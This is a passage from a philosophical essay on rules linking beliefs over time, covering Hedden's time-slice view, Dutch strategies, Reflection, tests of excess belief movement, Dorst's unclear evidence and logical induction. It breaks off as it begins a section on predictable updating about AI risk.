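Skeptics about rules that link beliefs at different times hope to explain away the appeal of those rules by finding rules for single moments that give similar results over time. *Time-slice epistemology for Bayesians* (Cassell 2025) examines several such proposals. Hedden's proposal gives exactly the same results only when a person forgets nothing and began with the right prior.

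| Situation | Conditionalization | Hedden's rule |
|---|---|---|
| She learns something, forgets nothing, and began with the right prior | Adjust to the new evidence | The same |
| She began with an eccentric prior | Keep it, and adjust to the new evidence | Drop it |
| She reaches Shangri-La by the mountains | Stay certain that she saw them | Fall to 50% |
| She no longer remembers a breakfast ten years ago | Stay certain of what she ate | Fall to what her present evidence supports |
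| She has just left the teleporter | Depends on whether she is the woman who entered it | Believe what her present evidence supports |

Suppose the patient knew that one in ten people like her has the illness, but for no good reason began 40% confident that she had it. After a positive result, conditionalization raises her confidence to 84%. Hedden's rule raises it to 46%, which is what it would have been if she had started at 10%.

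The cases of forgetting favor Hedden, but not decisively. A defender of conditionalization can say that it covers only learning, not forgetting. Hedden replies that it is then only part of a theory of rational belief, and that his own rule covers both. Michael Titelbaum has tried to extend rules linking different times to cover forgetting, and Hedden concedes that both approaches may give the right results. So forgetting shows that conditionalization is incomplete, but leaves open whether some other rule should link a person's beliefs over time.

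### Treating one's other selves as other people

Hedden replaces Reflection with Expert Deference. A person counts someone as an expert if she believes that he has all her evidence and more and evaluates it rationally. On the supposition that an expert has credence n in a claim, her own credence in it should be n. The rule treats a patient's own credence of 46% tomorrow the same way as her doctor's credence of 46%. It also applies to past beliefs. Someone who learns that ten years ago she believed she was eating cereal should now believe that she was eating cereal then.

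She can't match two experts who disagree, but Hedden argues that she could never be certain of such a disagreement. If she knew both experts' credences, each expert would know them too, since experts know everything she knows. Each would also know that the other knew, and so on without end. By Uniqueness, two rational experts share a prior, and the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who share a prior and have this common knowledge of each other's credences must have the same credence.

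For a person who doesn't know what the experts think, Hedden falls back on a proof like Briggs's proof of Qualified Reflection. Both proofs assume that the possible bodies of evidence are mutually exclusive, and a case of Williamson's shows why they need this assumption. A patient has exactly one of three diseases and thinks them equally likely. If she has the first, the laboratory will rule out the second, and if she has the second, it will rule out the first. If she has the third, it will rule out both. She will take in what the laboratory reports but draw no conclusion from what it leaves out. Today she is 67% confident that she has the first or the second disease, but she knows that tomorrow she will be either 50% confident of this or certain that it is false. On the supposition that she will be 50% confident, she should now be certain that she has one of the two, because if she had neither,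 she would learn that tomorrow.

Hedden leaves open whether an ideally rational person could miss the significance of what the laboratory left out. He points out that the case is as much a problem for Expert Deference as for the restricted versions of Reflection, so it gives no reason to treat one's future self as special.

Expert Deference rarely applies to an old opinion, however. The man with the diary has evidence that his earlier self lacked, so his earlier self isn't an expert in Hedden's sense. He has to weigh the entry as he would a remark by someone who knew some things he doesn't. Hedden points out that if two people make the same claim, the second person's word counts for less once we learn that he got the claim from the first. A person's opinions at two times usually have many causes in common, so their agreement is weak evidence. This would also explain, without giving up Impartiality,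 why people who guessed twice about the world's airports gained less from their second guess than they would have from a stranger's.

### What a Dutch strategy proves

Defenders of the time-slice view still have to answer the argument that a person whose credences don't fit together over time can be made to lose money. Hedden gives a numerical example. A bettor is 50% confident that it will rain before a race and 75% confident that a certain horse will win if it rains. But if it does rain, she will be only 65% confident that the horse will win. Today a bookmaker offers her two bets that she considers fair, with a cent added to make them attractive. If it rains, he offers a third on the same terms.

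| Outcome | First bet | Second bet | Third bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, horse wins | +$25 | +$5 | −$35 | −$5 |
| Rain, horse loses | −$75 | +$5 | +$65 | −$5 |
| No rain | $0 | −$5 | Not offered | −$5 |

She loses $5, to within a cent or two, whatever happens. Van Fraassen's bets on Table Hands work the same way, so critics of Reflection have to say either that both arguments fail or that they differ.

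David Christensen, who devised the LSQ case, thinks that both fail, and compares the bettor to a married couple. Suppose the husband is 60% confident of rain and the wife is 40% confident. A bookmaker sells him a 60-cent ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and sells her a 60-cent ticket that pays a dollar if it doesn't. Together they pay $1.20 and are certain to get back only $1, but neither need be irrational. They disagree with each other, and Christensen thinks a person may disagree with her earlier self in the same way.

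Hedden compares the bettor's two selves to the two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each prisoner does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Today's self gains a cent by accepting the first two bets, tomorrow's self gains a cent by accepting the third, and each would prefer the other to refuse. Prisoners needn't care about each other, whereas a person normally cares about her future self, but Hedden argues that caring doesn't help here. The two selves want the same thing, and they lose because they disagree about which bets will get it.

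The couple may disagree because they have different evidence, but that can't explain the bettor's change of opinion, since when it rains she still knows everything she knew the day before. If Uniqueness is true, at least one of her two opinions about the horse was a mistake, and a defender of the time-slice view can criticize that one, though the loss doesn't show which. A bookmaker could also profit from the patient with the eccentric prior if he knew that a positive result would lead her to correct her mistake and move to 46%. He would make about 17 cents on each dollar at stake, even though correcting the mistake is the most sensible thing she does.

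Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher object that these strategies fail even against one person. A bettor who can see the third bet coming will refuse the first two, and so lose nothing. Brian Skyrms replied in 1993 that the argument for conditionalization survives even if the bettor looks ahead. For example, suppose the bookmaker will offer the third bet if it rains, whatever she decides today. By her present credences, taking it will then cost her $10 on average, and she knows she will take it. Refusing the first two bets wouldn't prevent this and would mean giving up a cent, so she accepts them and is certain to lose money.

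Looking ahead therefore doesn't always protect her. But the example also suggests why Hedden is unmoved. Today's self has done as well as she could, given what tomorrow's self was going to do. Like Ulysses, she needs someone else to restrain her, or at least to keep her money out of her reach.

### Incoherence and self-doubt

Briggs rejects Christensen's comparison because people need some coherence over time to draw inferences and make plans. If someone manages her beliefs properly, her earlier and later selves will agree better than two strangers would. She may change her mind, but she shouldn't have a policy of changing it in ways that make no sense to her now. Briggs therefore keeps the argument for conditionalization and looks for a flaw in the argument for Reflection.

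Briggs distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt. Someone who believes both that the bank is open and that it is closed is incoherent, because her beliefs can't both be true. Someone who suspects that she has contradictory beliefs about the bank has what Briggs calls self-doubt. She must be wrong about something, either the bank or her own mind, but what she suspects could be true. The test is whether the beliefs can be supposed true together, which is impossible in the first case and easy in the second.

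Applied to bets, the test is to take the ones a person actually accepts and work out how they would have turned out if other things had been true, including things about her own credences. If she would have lost in every possible case, the bets reveal incoherence. Suppose the bettor on Table Hands turns out to be 50% confident tomorrow. The bookmaker buys nothing back, and she loses 1/30. But if her credence had been 1/3 and the horse had lost, the bets she made today, which cost about 0.78, would have paid 1 + 1/12. She would have been 0.30 ahead, because the test doesn't count selling back the ticket, which she did not actually do. So violating Reflection reveals only self-doubt, the suspicion that one will fail to conditionalize, which is reasonable for people who may be drugged or forgetful.

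The bets on the rainy race come out differently. Briggs assumes that the bettor can't be mistaken about the evidence she receives, so only the cases that match what she learns count. Whether she learns that it rained or that it didn't, she loses $5 in all of those cases.

The result depends on holding her evidence fixed while letting her credences vary. Anna Mahtani found a weakness in this approach, and Rescorla endorses her objection in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*. Suppose the woman who expects to take LSQ also knows that afterwards she will be certain, and right, that she is 99% confident she can fly. This gives her no more reason to believe now that she can fly. But her later credence is now part of her later evidence, so Briggs's test holds it fixed. The cases in which she would have made money no longer count, and the test wrongly classifies her as incoherent.

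### What the bookmaker has to know

Rescorla finds a different flaw in van Fraassen's argument. The bookmaker has to buy back the ticket on Table Hands exactly when the bettor's credence is 1/3, so he has to know her credence infallibly. Suppose it is 1/3, but he thinks it isn't and doesn't make his offer. If the horse then loses, she is 0.30 ahead. Briggs's test uncovers the same profitable case, but Rescorla needs only an ordinary mistake by the bookmaker to reach it.

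Van Fraassen might reply that the bettor surely knows her own credence, so it is only fair for the bookmaker to know it too. Rescorla denies that she knows it. Hardly anyone can tell a credence of 1/3 from one very slightly lower, and people also make bigger mistakes about what they believe. A lawyer who is privately almost sure that his client is guilty may persuade himself that he thinks otherwise. One might also object that settling a bet about the bettor's credence requires finding out what it was, but that can wait until after the race, whereas the bookmaker has to act before it.

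Lewis's argument for conditionalization, the model for Hedden's example, has a similar weakness, because it assumes that the evidence both parties receive is true. Suppose the bettor and the bookmaker both misread a weather report and become certain that it rained when it didn't. The bookmaker offers the third bet. If the horse loses, she wins $65 on that bet and loses $5 on the second, so she is $60 ahead. Rescorla repairs the strategy by having the bookmaker offer the third bet whatever the two of them believe, but make it void unless it really rained. If she thinks it stayed dry, she will regard the bet as harmless and accept it. She loses $5 in every case, even when both are wrong about the weather. He still has to know something in advance about how she will react to rain, but he no longer needs infallible access to anything.

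No such repair is possible for Reflection. Rescorla proves that a person who has coherent credences and conditionalizes on whatever she becomes certain of can't be forced into a sure loss in this setting, even if she violates Reflection. If the bettor becomes certain that her credence in Table Hands is 1/3 and conditionalizes on this, her credence becomes 1/4, so she now has a false belief about her own credence. She will also refuse to sell the ticket for 2/3, because she thinks it is worth 3/4. Rescorla admits that this is a strange way to change one's mind, but the proof covers ordinary evidence too.

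Rescorla's diagnosis is probably the most convincing account of why the two arguments differ. It doesn't require deciding which beliefs to hold fixed, and it handles Mahtani's case, since a woman who admits she could be wrong about her own credences doesn't regard the loss as guaranteed. But it doesn't answer Christensen's point about the couple. Rescorla leaves open whether the argument for conditionalization succeeds, and nothing he proves shows that a loss shared between two selves is a fault in either of them.

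### Changing one's mind for no reason

The main intuition against the time-slice view is that something is wrong with people who keep changing their minds without learning anything new. Hedden himself gives the example of Fickle Frank, a physicist who is fairly sure at breakfast that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right. Frank prefers a rival by mid-morning, another at lunch and yet another by teatime, though he has learned nothing in between. It would not seem odd if four different physicists each held one of these views.

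Hedden's explanation is that the physicists at the conference have different evidence, whereas Frank's evidence stays the same all day. By Uniqueness, that evidence supports only one set of credences, so Frank must be wrong for most of the day, and no further rule against switching is needed.

This relies heavily on Uniqueness, which many philosophers reject. Gideon Rosen thinks it obvious that reasonable people can disagree on the same evidence, as juries and paleontologists do. Hedden replies that jurors who hear the same testimony still differ in their memories and background knowledge, and that a juror can fall short of ideal rationality without being foolish. He also thinks that the same evidence can't support opposite conclusions, and that anyone who thinks it can must regard her own opinion as arbitrary, because she could have started from a different prior and been just as rational.

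It is hard to say what would make one prior the right one. Attempts to derive it from a few formal principles have all failed, and Hedden thinks that less formal considerations, such as simplicity and explanatory power, must determine it. These can conflict, and there may be no best way to weigh them. In that case, he says, a person should have a vague opinion that covers all the permissible priors rather than pick one. Van Fraassen allows such vague opinions, and Sarah Moss, another defender of the time-slice approach, also argues that people should have them in such cases.

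Suppose the evidence gives about equal support to the four views Frank goes through. His colleague Stella has the same evidence and is fairly sure of the many-worlds interpretation all day. On Hedden's account, she is as unreasonable as Frank at every moment, because both are too confident. Yet Frank seems to have a fault that she lacks. The fault can't be that he is less likely to be right, because if exactly one of the four views is true, he holds it for about a quarter of the day, while she has a one-in-four chance of holding it all day.

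Hedden mentions another proposal that would help here, namely that at each moment a person should have no plan or disposition to abandon her current credences for no reason. Frank is then already unreliable at breakfast, whatever he goes on to think at lunch. But Hedden notes that a disposition may fail to show itself, and under the proposal, someone who switched once by a fluke wouldn't count as irrational.

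Hedden also has to consider people who lose evidence because of a bias. Suppose a man's racial prejudice makes him forget whatever counts against a belief he likes. Hedden says that if the man is still prejudiced, he is irrational for that reason, but his belief may be a rational response to the evidence he has left. If he has since lost the prejudice, neither he nor the belief need be irrational. Hedden compares him to someone whose bias kept him out of the bookshops where he would have found the evidence. By contrast, ignoring evidence one still has remains irrational on the time-slice view, because that evidence still counts.

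### Plans and reasoning

Frank's real disadvantage may be practical, since he will never finish an experiment that takes a week. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Hedden's *Reasons without Persons*, which extends his view to action, gives the example of a student who wants a degree. She has to choose a subject and stick to it, which seems to require some stable plan or commitment.

A defender of the time-slice view can say that the student has a good reason to continue at each moment, because changing subjects would waste the work she has done. This doesn't obviously cover plans that are still vague. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that a theory of rationality needs at least one rule for reasoning over time, which tells people to fill in the details of their partial plans. Suppose a woman decides in January to visit her sister in the summer. She may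 not have to buy a ticket on any particular day, but if August ends and she never has, something went wrong. The article also explores how the time-slice view might handle this case. The view could say that each day she should compare buying now with waiting, and that by some point waiting is no longer reasonable.

Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, objects that some rules govern mental processes, which take time, and that Hedden's arguments don't count against these rules. A juror might work through the evidence until she reaches the testimony she likes, then stop. Her beliefs at each moment may fit the evidence she has considered so far, but she has conducted the inquiry badly. Podgorski argues that even if Synchronicity were true, it wouldn't justify rejecting such rules, because it concerns what attitudes a person should have at a time. Hedden's book, as quoted in Lenman's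 *Reasons without Humans*, defines Synchronicity more broadly, as the claim that all requirements of rationality are synchronic, meaning that they apply to single moments. This version does rule out Podgorski's process rules, but Hedden then needs an argument against them as well as against conditionalization.

The best answer for the time-slice view is to accept rules for reasoning but deny that they are basic. Stopping early would then be a mistake because people who do it tend to end up with beliefs their evidence doesn't support. This explanation seems plausible for the juror, but it would fail if some way of reasoning reliably led to the right beliefs at every later moment and was still irrational.

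### What would change either side's mind

The two sides often agree, because defenders of the time-slice view can use Uniqueness to criticize most of the changes in belief that conditionalization rules out. They disagree about a person who switches from one opinion to another while her evidence stays the same, when both opinions are reasonable given that evidence. Defenders of rules linking different times think the switch itself is a mistake, while defenders of the time-slice view see nothing to criticize. Hedden doubts that such cases exist.

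Frank is a poor test case because he remembers his earlier views and has projects that his switching ruins. A better one would be a man whose evidence permits either 60% or 70% confidence in some claim. He goes to bed at 60% and wakes up at 70%, doesn't remember his earlier opinion, and has no plans that depend on it. If he still seems to have made a mistake, neither his present state of mind nor his projects can explain it, and Hedden would need a rule that links his beliefs on the two days. If he doesn't, people probably object to fickleness because of its effects on inquiry and planning. It seems more natural to say that he has made no mistake. Hedden reaches a similar verdict about a case in which a demon keeps changing a person's experiences and erasing her memory of the changes. He thinks her beliefs should change with her experiences, which is unfortunate but not irrational.

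Dutch strategies are unlikely to persuade either side, since no one can say what a joint loss proves without first deciding whether a person's earlier and later selves should answer for it together. Impartiality is easier to test, and Podgorski, who rejects Hedden's case against rules linking different times, considers it well motivated. Refuting it would take a case in which a person foresees her own later opinion and someone else's, both based on the same evidence and equally good reasoning, and an explanation of why only her own deserves deference. Van Fraassen's appeal to commitment is the best-known attempt, but it doesn't fit the case of the patient and her doctor.

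## How far a person can predict her own changes of mind

Hedden's rule and conditionalization give the same advice to a person who starts from a sensible prior, learns only truths and forgets nothing. Like the patient waiting for her test result, she can't expect her credence to rise or fall on average. She can still say a lot about how her opinion is likely to change, and other people can check her past opinions for signs that she isn't learning this way.

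### Average and direction

The patient's sum can be written out for any pieces of evidence E₁ to Eₙ of which exactly one will turn up. The expected future credence in A is

P(E₁) × P(A | E₁) + … + P(Eₙ) × P(A | Eₙ)
= P(A and E₁) + … + P(A and Eₙ) = P(A)

The same calculation applies after each new thing she learns, so whatever has happened so far, the expected value of her next credence equals her present one. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale. A gambler's money in a fair game is another example.

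On internet forums this result is usually called "conservation of expected evidence", a name the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it in an August 2007 blog post. According to LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a small chance of strong evidence in one direction has to balance a large chance of weak evidence in the other. People break this rule. In 1631 the priest Friedrich Spee complained that witch-hunters took a wicked life as proof of guilt, and a virtuous life as proof too, on the grounds that witches like to seem good. But if a wicked life makes it more likely that a woman is a witch, a virtuous one has to make it less likely.

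A reasonable person can sometimes predict which way her opinion will move. Suppose a woman is 99% sure that her passport is in a drawer, and she is about to look. There is a 99% chance that her credence will rise by one point and a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points. She can be almost certain that it will rise, even though the expected change is zero.

The same thing can happen over a long period. The economists Augenblick and Rabin use the example of a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe first. Say there are 30 days left and a 1% chance of a gaffe each day. An observer should be about 74% confident that he will win. Each quiet day should raise her confidence by a little under a point, and a gaffe should reduce it to 0. So there is a 74% chance that she will become slightly more confident every day for a month. She still shouldn't become certain now, because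 there is a 26% chance that her confidence will fall to 0.

### The limit on large changes

She can't be nearly so sure of a large rise. Let p be her present credence, and let m be the chance that it will ever reach x times p. Suppose she will stop following the question the first time her credence reaches xp. Her expected final credence is still p, because she conditionalizes on everything she learns before she stops. With chance m she finishes at xp or above, and otherwise she finishes at 0 or above. So p is at least m times xp, which means that m is at most 1/x.

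| Present credence | Highest chance of ever reaching 50% | Highest chance of ever reaching 90% | Highest chance of ever reaching 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1.1% | 1% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.6% | 5% |
| 10% | 20% | 11% | 10% |
| 30% | 60% | 33% | 30% |

These are upper limits, reached only if her credence falls to 0 whenever it doesn't rise to the target. Most evidence is less decisive.

The limit also applies to losing confidence, because becoming less sure of a claim means becoming more sure that it is false. Someone who is 90% sure of a claim is 10% sure that it is false, so the chance that she will ever drop to 50% is at most 1 in 5. If she says she is 90% sure but has a 1 in 3 chance of coming to think it's a toss-up, she has to change one of the two numbers. The small-town scientist who was 90% confident in her hypothesis made a mistake of this kind.

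All of this concerns the chances as she sees them. If she started with a foolish prior, her opinions may well move much further than she thought possible.

### Checking a record of past opinions

A person who is too easily swayed by the news will keep changing her mind without getting much closer to an answer. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2021) turned this observation into a test that doesn't require knowing what evidence she had. They measure her uncertainty about a claim by p(1 − p), where p is her credence. Her uncertainty is highest, at 0.25, when her credence is 50%, and 0 when she is certain. They measure how much she has changed her mind by the sum of the squared changes in her credence, which they call movement. If she conditionalizes, her expected movement equals the expected fall in her uncertainty.

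The proof is short. When her credence changes from p to q, the squared change minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

Credence is a martingale, so the average of q is p and the right-hand side is 0 on average. The same is true of every change, and therefore of the total.

The patient's expected movement equals her expected drop in uncertainty, as it should. She has a 20% chance of moving from 10% to 46% and an 80% chance of dropping to 1%, so her expected movement is 0.2 × 0.36² + 0.8 × 0.09², or 0.032. Her uncertainty falls from 0.09 to an average of 0.058, which is also a drop of 0.032. The worrier, who goes to 90% after a positive result, has an expected movement of 0.134, but her uncertainty falls by an average of only 0.064, so she moves about twice as much as she should.

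We can learn little from applying the test to a single path. Suppose a man's credence in a claim goes from 0.1 to 0.5, back to 0.1, up to 0.5 again, and finally to 0 when he learns that the claim is false. His movement is 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.73. The expected movement for a question that gets settled is his initial uncertainty, 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so he moved about eight times as much as expected. But 0.09 is an average over all the paths his credence could have taken. On many of them it would have slipped to 0, so a few can have far more movement than the average. Augenblick and Rabin prove that someone who starts at 10% and reasons well will move more than 1.64 at most 5% of the time. They expect the true cutoff to be lower, but 0.73 is well below the one they can prove.

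The limit on large changes counts against him more. The chance of going from 0.1 to 0.5 is at most 1/5, the chance of then falling back to 0.1 is at most 5/9, and the chance of rising to 0.5 again is at most 1/5, so the chance of all three is at most 1/45. Even so, a man who follows 45 such questions might have one path like this without making any mistake. A critic who picks the oddest path from a whole record will always find something improbable.

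It is even harder to show from one path of beliefs that someone changes her mind too little. If the politician makes no gaffe, the total movement in his observer's beliefs is about 0.002, compared with an expected 0.19, even though she has reasoned perfectly.

The test therefore needs a lot of data. In a 2019 manuscript of the article, Augenblick and Rabin apply the test to forecasts by volunteers, an algorithm and a betting market.

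| Source of the credences | Recorded credences | Events | Movement divided by fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,408 volunteers forecasting geopolitical events, 2011–2014 | 593,218 | 291 | 1.20 |
| Fangraphs, a website that estimates each baseball team's chance of winning during the game, 2006–2010 | 926,083 | 11,753 | 0.93 |
| Prices on Betfair, a British betting exchange, during sports matches, 2006–2014 | 7,422,530 | 286,257 | 1.05 |

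The volunteers' forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. Careless reporting could inflate the figure, but it would explain all of the excess only if a forecaster whose real credence was 50% routinely misreported it by about 13 points, which Augenblick and Rabin find implausible. Excess movement also seems to be a lasting trait. Among volunteers who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of a year had a correlation of 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. The organizers paid volunteers for taking part and not for accuracy, so they may have been less careful than people with something at stake.

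The market did much better, and its ratio drops to 1.01 when very small trades are left out. The baseball algorithm moved slightly too little. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that it may rely on old games that no longer resemble current ones, or leave out how a game reached its present score. It is still well calibrated, because its forecasts are based on how often teams in similar situations have won. A forecaster can therefore be right 80% of the time when she says 80% and still change her forecasts in ways that make no sense.

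Too much movement means that credences tend to drift back toward 50%. A volunteer with a record like this who is now at 85% has some reason to expect her credence to fall soon, and so to lower it now. She can't learn the cause from the test, because overreacting to news and forgetting what she knew both produce the same excess movement. The test also can't detect someone who reasons well from a bad starting point.

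### Evidence that is hard to read

The martingale result assumes that she will know exactly what she has learned. Elga thinks that this is sometimes too much to ask. In *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle* (2013), he discusses a clock face with no marks on it, an example he takes from Timothy Williamson and David Christensen. The minute hand jumps from one minute to the next. Someone who glances at it when it shows 12:17 should be 99% confident that the time is 12:16, 12:17 or 12:18, and about equally confident in each. If it had shown 12:18, she should have divided that confidence between 12:17, 12:18 and 12:19. So what her glance supports depends on the hand's exact position, which she can't see.

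She is 99% confident that the time is within a minute of 12:17. But she thinks she should be that confident only if the time is exactly 12:17, and only about 66% confident if it is 12:16 or 12:18. Her estimate of how confident she should be is therefore about 77%, far below her actual confidence.

Elga concludes that her credence needn't match her estimate of the rational credence. Each candidate for the rational opinion gives some probability to another candidate being right, so when she supposes that one of them is right, she should update it on that information before deferring to it. This resembles his advice to tell one's later self what it has forgotten. If the rational opinion is the one that centers on 12:18, the time must be 12:18, which is within a minute of 12:17. The same goes for the other two candidates, so she can keep her 99% credence.

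Evidence like this doesn't have to move her in a predictable direction. Suppose that before she looks, she thinks all sixty positions of the hand are equally likely, so she is 50% confident that it shows an even minute. If it does, two of the three minutes she can't tell apart after looking are odd, so her credence in "even" should fall to about a third. If it shows an odd minute, her credence in "even" should rise to about two thirds. Her average later credence is still 50%, but her later opinion will always lean the wrong way, so anyone who has to bet on whether the minute is even should refuse to look at the clock.

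In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) asks whether evidence can be unclear and still worth having, partly because people can often predict where their opinions are heading. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen had to choose between Harvard and Oxford for graduate school. He had no view on whether philosophers can draw a sharp line between statements that are true because of what their words mean and statements that are true because of how the world is. Most students at Oxford thought they could and most at Harvard thought they couldn't, so he could tell which way each university would push him, even though his choice was no evidence about the question.

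Dorst relies on *Deference Done Better*, a 2021 paper he wrote with several colleagues, to decide when a foreseen change is rational. It proposes that a person should defer to a later opinion if, for every decision, she would rather have it made using that opinion than her present one. This principle is weaker than Reflection. It requires only that, supposing her later credence in a claim will be *at least* r, her present credence in it is at least r, and it extends the same condition to her estimates of other quantities. The person looking at the clock fails to meet it, because if she supposes that she will be at least two-thirds confident in "even", she can be sure that the minute is odd.

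The weaker principle allows her to expect her credence to change, but it keeps a version of the limit on large changes. Suppose there is a chance m that her credence will end up at r or higher, and the claim is at least r likely to be true if it does. Then her present credence must be at least m times r. So even if she expects to become more confident, the chance that her credence will at least double is at most one half.

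### Dorst's word searches

Dorst's main example is a word puzzle with missing letters. Haley has seven seconds to decide whether any English word fits. The experimenter tosses a fair coin and shows her a puzzle with a solution if it lands heads, and one without if it lands tails. Suppose she finds a word in half of the puzzles that have one. If she finds a word, she should be certain the coin landed heads. If she doesn't, it is harder to say what she should think, because she may have overlooked an obvious word.

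A standard Bayesian would say she has learned only that she found nothing, so her credence in heads should fall to 1/3. Dorst thinks she can also respond to how word-like the letters look, without being sure that she is responding correctly. In his model, her rational credence in heads after finding nothing is 2/3 if there is a word and 1/3 if there isn't.

| Outcome | Chance | Credence in heads, standard model | Credence in heads, Dorst's model |
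|---|---|---|---|
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| There is a word and she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| She finds a word | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average credence | | 50% | 58% |
| Average squared error | | 0.17 | 0.08 |

If she didn't look at the puzzle, her credence would stay at 50% and her squared error would be 0.25. So in Dorst's model she can expect the search to make her much more accurate, and also to raise her credence in heads.

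He tested whether people drift this way. Some participants saw solvable puzzles when the coin landed heads, as Haley does, and others saw them when it landed tails. After four coins, the average credence in heads was 57.7% in the first group and 36.3% in the second. In a control condition, people saw a marble drawn from one of two urns instead of a puzzle. This evidence was sometimes as weak as failing to find a word, but it was easy to interpret. The two groups drifted apart there too, though much less.

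The experiment shows that an observer can predict how people's opinions will move, but not that the participants were reasoning well. They may have given too little weight to finding nothing. The marbles partly control for this, because a general tendency to underreact to weak evidence would have shown up there too. But to interpret a failed search, people have to judge how good they are at finding words, and they could easily underestimate this.

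Dorst makes a more surprising claim about repeated searches. If Haley does 100 searches with 100 separate coins, her confidence that more than half of the coins landed heads should typically rise from 46% to about 97%, and she can predict the whole rise at the start. This violates even the weaker version of the limit, on which the chance of ending at 97% would be at most 47%. So at the start she can't want to let her later self make her decisions about the coins.

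Dorst avoids this problem by having her forget the letters after each search and remember only how confident she was. He then requires each step to improve her opinions only on the questions she cares about, such as how the coins landed. Every search meets this condition at the time she does it, but the series as a whole does not. He thinks something similar happens to people who move to a liberal city or a conservative town and get better at spotting evidence for one side.

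### Objections to Dorst

Some philosophers deny that evidence can be unclear in the way Dorst needs. Skipper, in *Does Rationality Demand Higher-Order Certainty?*, argues that a rational person is always certain what she should believe, because otherwise she may believe something while doubting that she ought to. He denies that this certainty would make her insensitive to evidence that she has reasoned badly. Unclear evidence would let people expect their beliefs to drift, and Dorst mentions that Bernhard Salow instead takes this as a reason to think that evidence is never unclear in this way.

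*Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock* raises a different objection, that Christensen and Elga ignore the kind of error an ideal observer can make, which is random and not systematic. In their version, the viewer's confidence always centers on the true time, so she could work out the time if she could examine her own credences. With ordinary blurred vision, the time that seems most likely to her would often be off by a minute. She would know how the clock looked to her and could conditionalize on that, and the martingale result would hold again.

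One can say the same about Haley. If her credence goes to 2/3 only when there is a word, she can be certain that there is one as soon as she notices that her credence is 2/3. Dorst replies that 2/3 is the credence she *ought* to have, and that she can know what her credence is without knowing whether it is the right one. He also thinks people can be sensitive to a difference without being able to detect it with certainty. This seems true of most real judgments, such as whether a face looks honest.

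But even if Dorst is right about this, someone who knows that she will drift can usually do better. In his model, Haley's credence in heads after a failed search averages 44%, although only a third of failed searches involve a word. If she decided in advance to subtract 11 points whenever she found nothing, her average squared error on those searches would fall from 0.111 to 0.099. For this she needs to know only her own credence and her usual drift. Dorst says in a note that his account assumes no better way of updating is available. That may be true for a person who has never thought about her drift, but it is much less plausible for someone who has predicted it, and the case was supposed to be about people who can predict their drift.

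Such a plan is still difficult to follow, because after each search the person will think that the credence she has reached is her best guess, and the correction will look like a mistake. She has to trust the plan over her later judgment, as Ulysses did, though she has not been exposed to an influence as strong as the Sirens' song.

### Not knowing what day it is

People can also foresee a change of mind when they will lose track of time, as Elga's train passenger did. The best-known example is Sleeping Beauty. On Sunday, experimenters put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

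In 2000 Elga answered 1/3. If the experiment took place 100 times, there would be about 50 awakenings after heads and 100 after tails. On this view her credence goes from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on waking, and she knows on Sunday that it will. The philosopher David Lewis thought it should stay at 1/2, because she knew all along that she would wake up and so learns nothing about the coin. But Lewis had to accept that if she hears that it is Monday, she should become 2/3 confident of heads, even if the coin won't be tossed until Monday night.

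The derivation of the martingale result doesn't cover Sleeping Beauty, because the truth of "today is Monday" can change while she gathers evidence about it. The puzzle is less relevant to ordinary changes of mind, since people rarely expect to wake up not knowing whether they have already lived through the same day.

### Thinking without new evidence

Conditionalization also does not cover a person who changes her mind just by thinking. It assumes that she is already certain of every logical and mathematical truth, so a mathematician who follows it could never wonder whether a theorem is true. Real people do wonder about such things, which raises the question of whether they can predict what they will conclude.

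Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, in *Logical Induction* (2016), study an idealized reasoner that observes only its own calculations and improves its credences in mathematical claims day by day, as it finds proofs and has more time to think. They treat its credences as prices for bets and require that no reasonably fast betting strategy can win unlimited amounts from it while risking only a limited loss. They prove that its present credence in a claim comes to match the average credence it expects to have at a chosen later date. It therefore doesn't expect further thought to raise or lower that credence on average.

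A match between averages isn't enough for trust, as the case of the clock shows. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper on the same reasoner, notes that it could have a credence of 50% in a claim and expect no net change without trusting its future beliefs. It might expect to become certain of the claim only if the claim is false. A further theorem rules this out. Roughly, the reasoner's present credence in a claim, supposing that its later credence will be above r, is at least r. This is almost the same condition as the weaker trust principle in *Deference Done Better*, though here it follows from the requirement about bets. The theorem holds only if the reasoner's information about its later credence is slightly imprecise, since exact information would lead to paradoxes about claims that refer to their own future credence.

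In these results, the gap between the present credence and the expected later one shrinks toward 0 in the long run, but it can be large on any particular day. The algorithm is also far too slow for anyone to use, and people are not obliged to reason like it. Still, it is a reasonable standard for someone about to spend a month thinking hard about a question. If she expects to end the month more confident than she is now, she should either raise her credence today or say what she thinks will go wrong with her thinking. She can often identify a problem, such as a plan to read mostly authors she already agrees with.

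## Anticipated changes of mind about AI risk

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks many people will become more worried about AI for reasons they could already have taken into account. His essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) concerns the risk of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, caused by AI systems that don't act as intended. People who weren't worried about this risk often become worried when a company releases a much better model. That makes sense if AI improved faster than they expected, or if they learned something else, such as that experts are quitting over the risk, but it makes less sense if they expected the improvement.

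### Worrying too late

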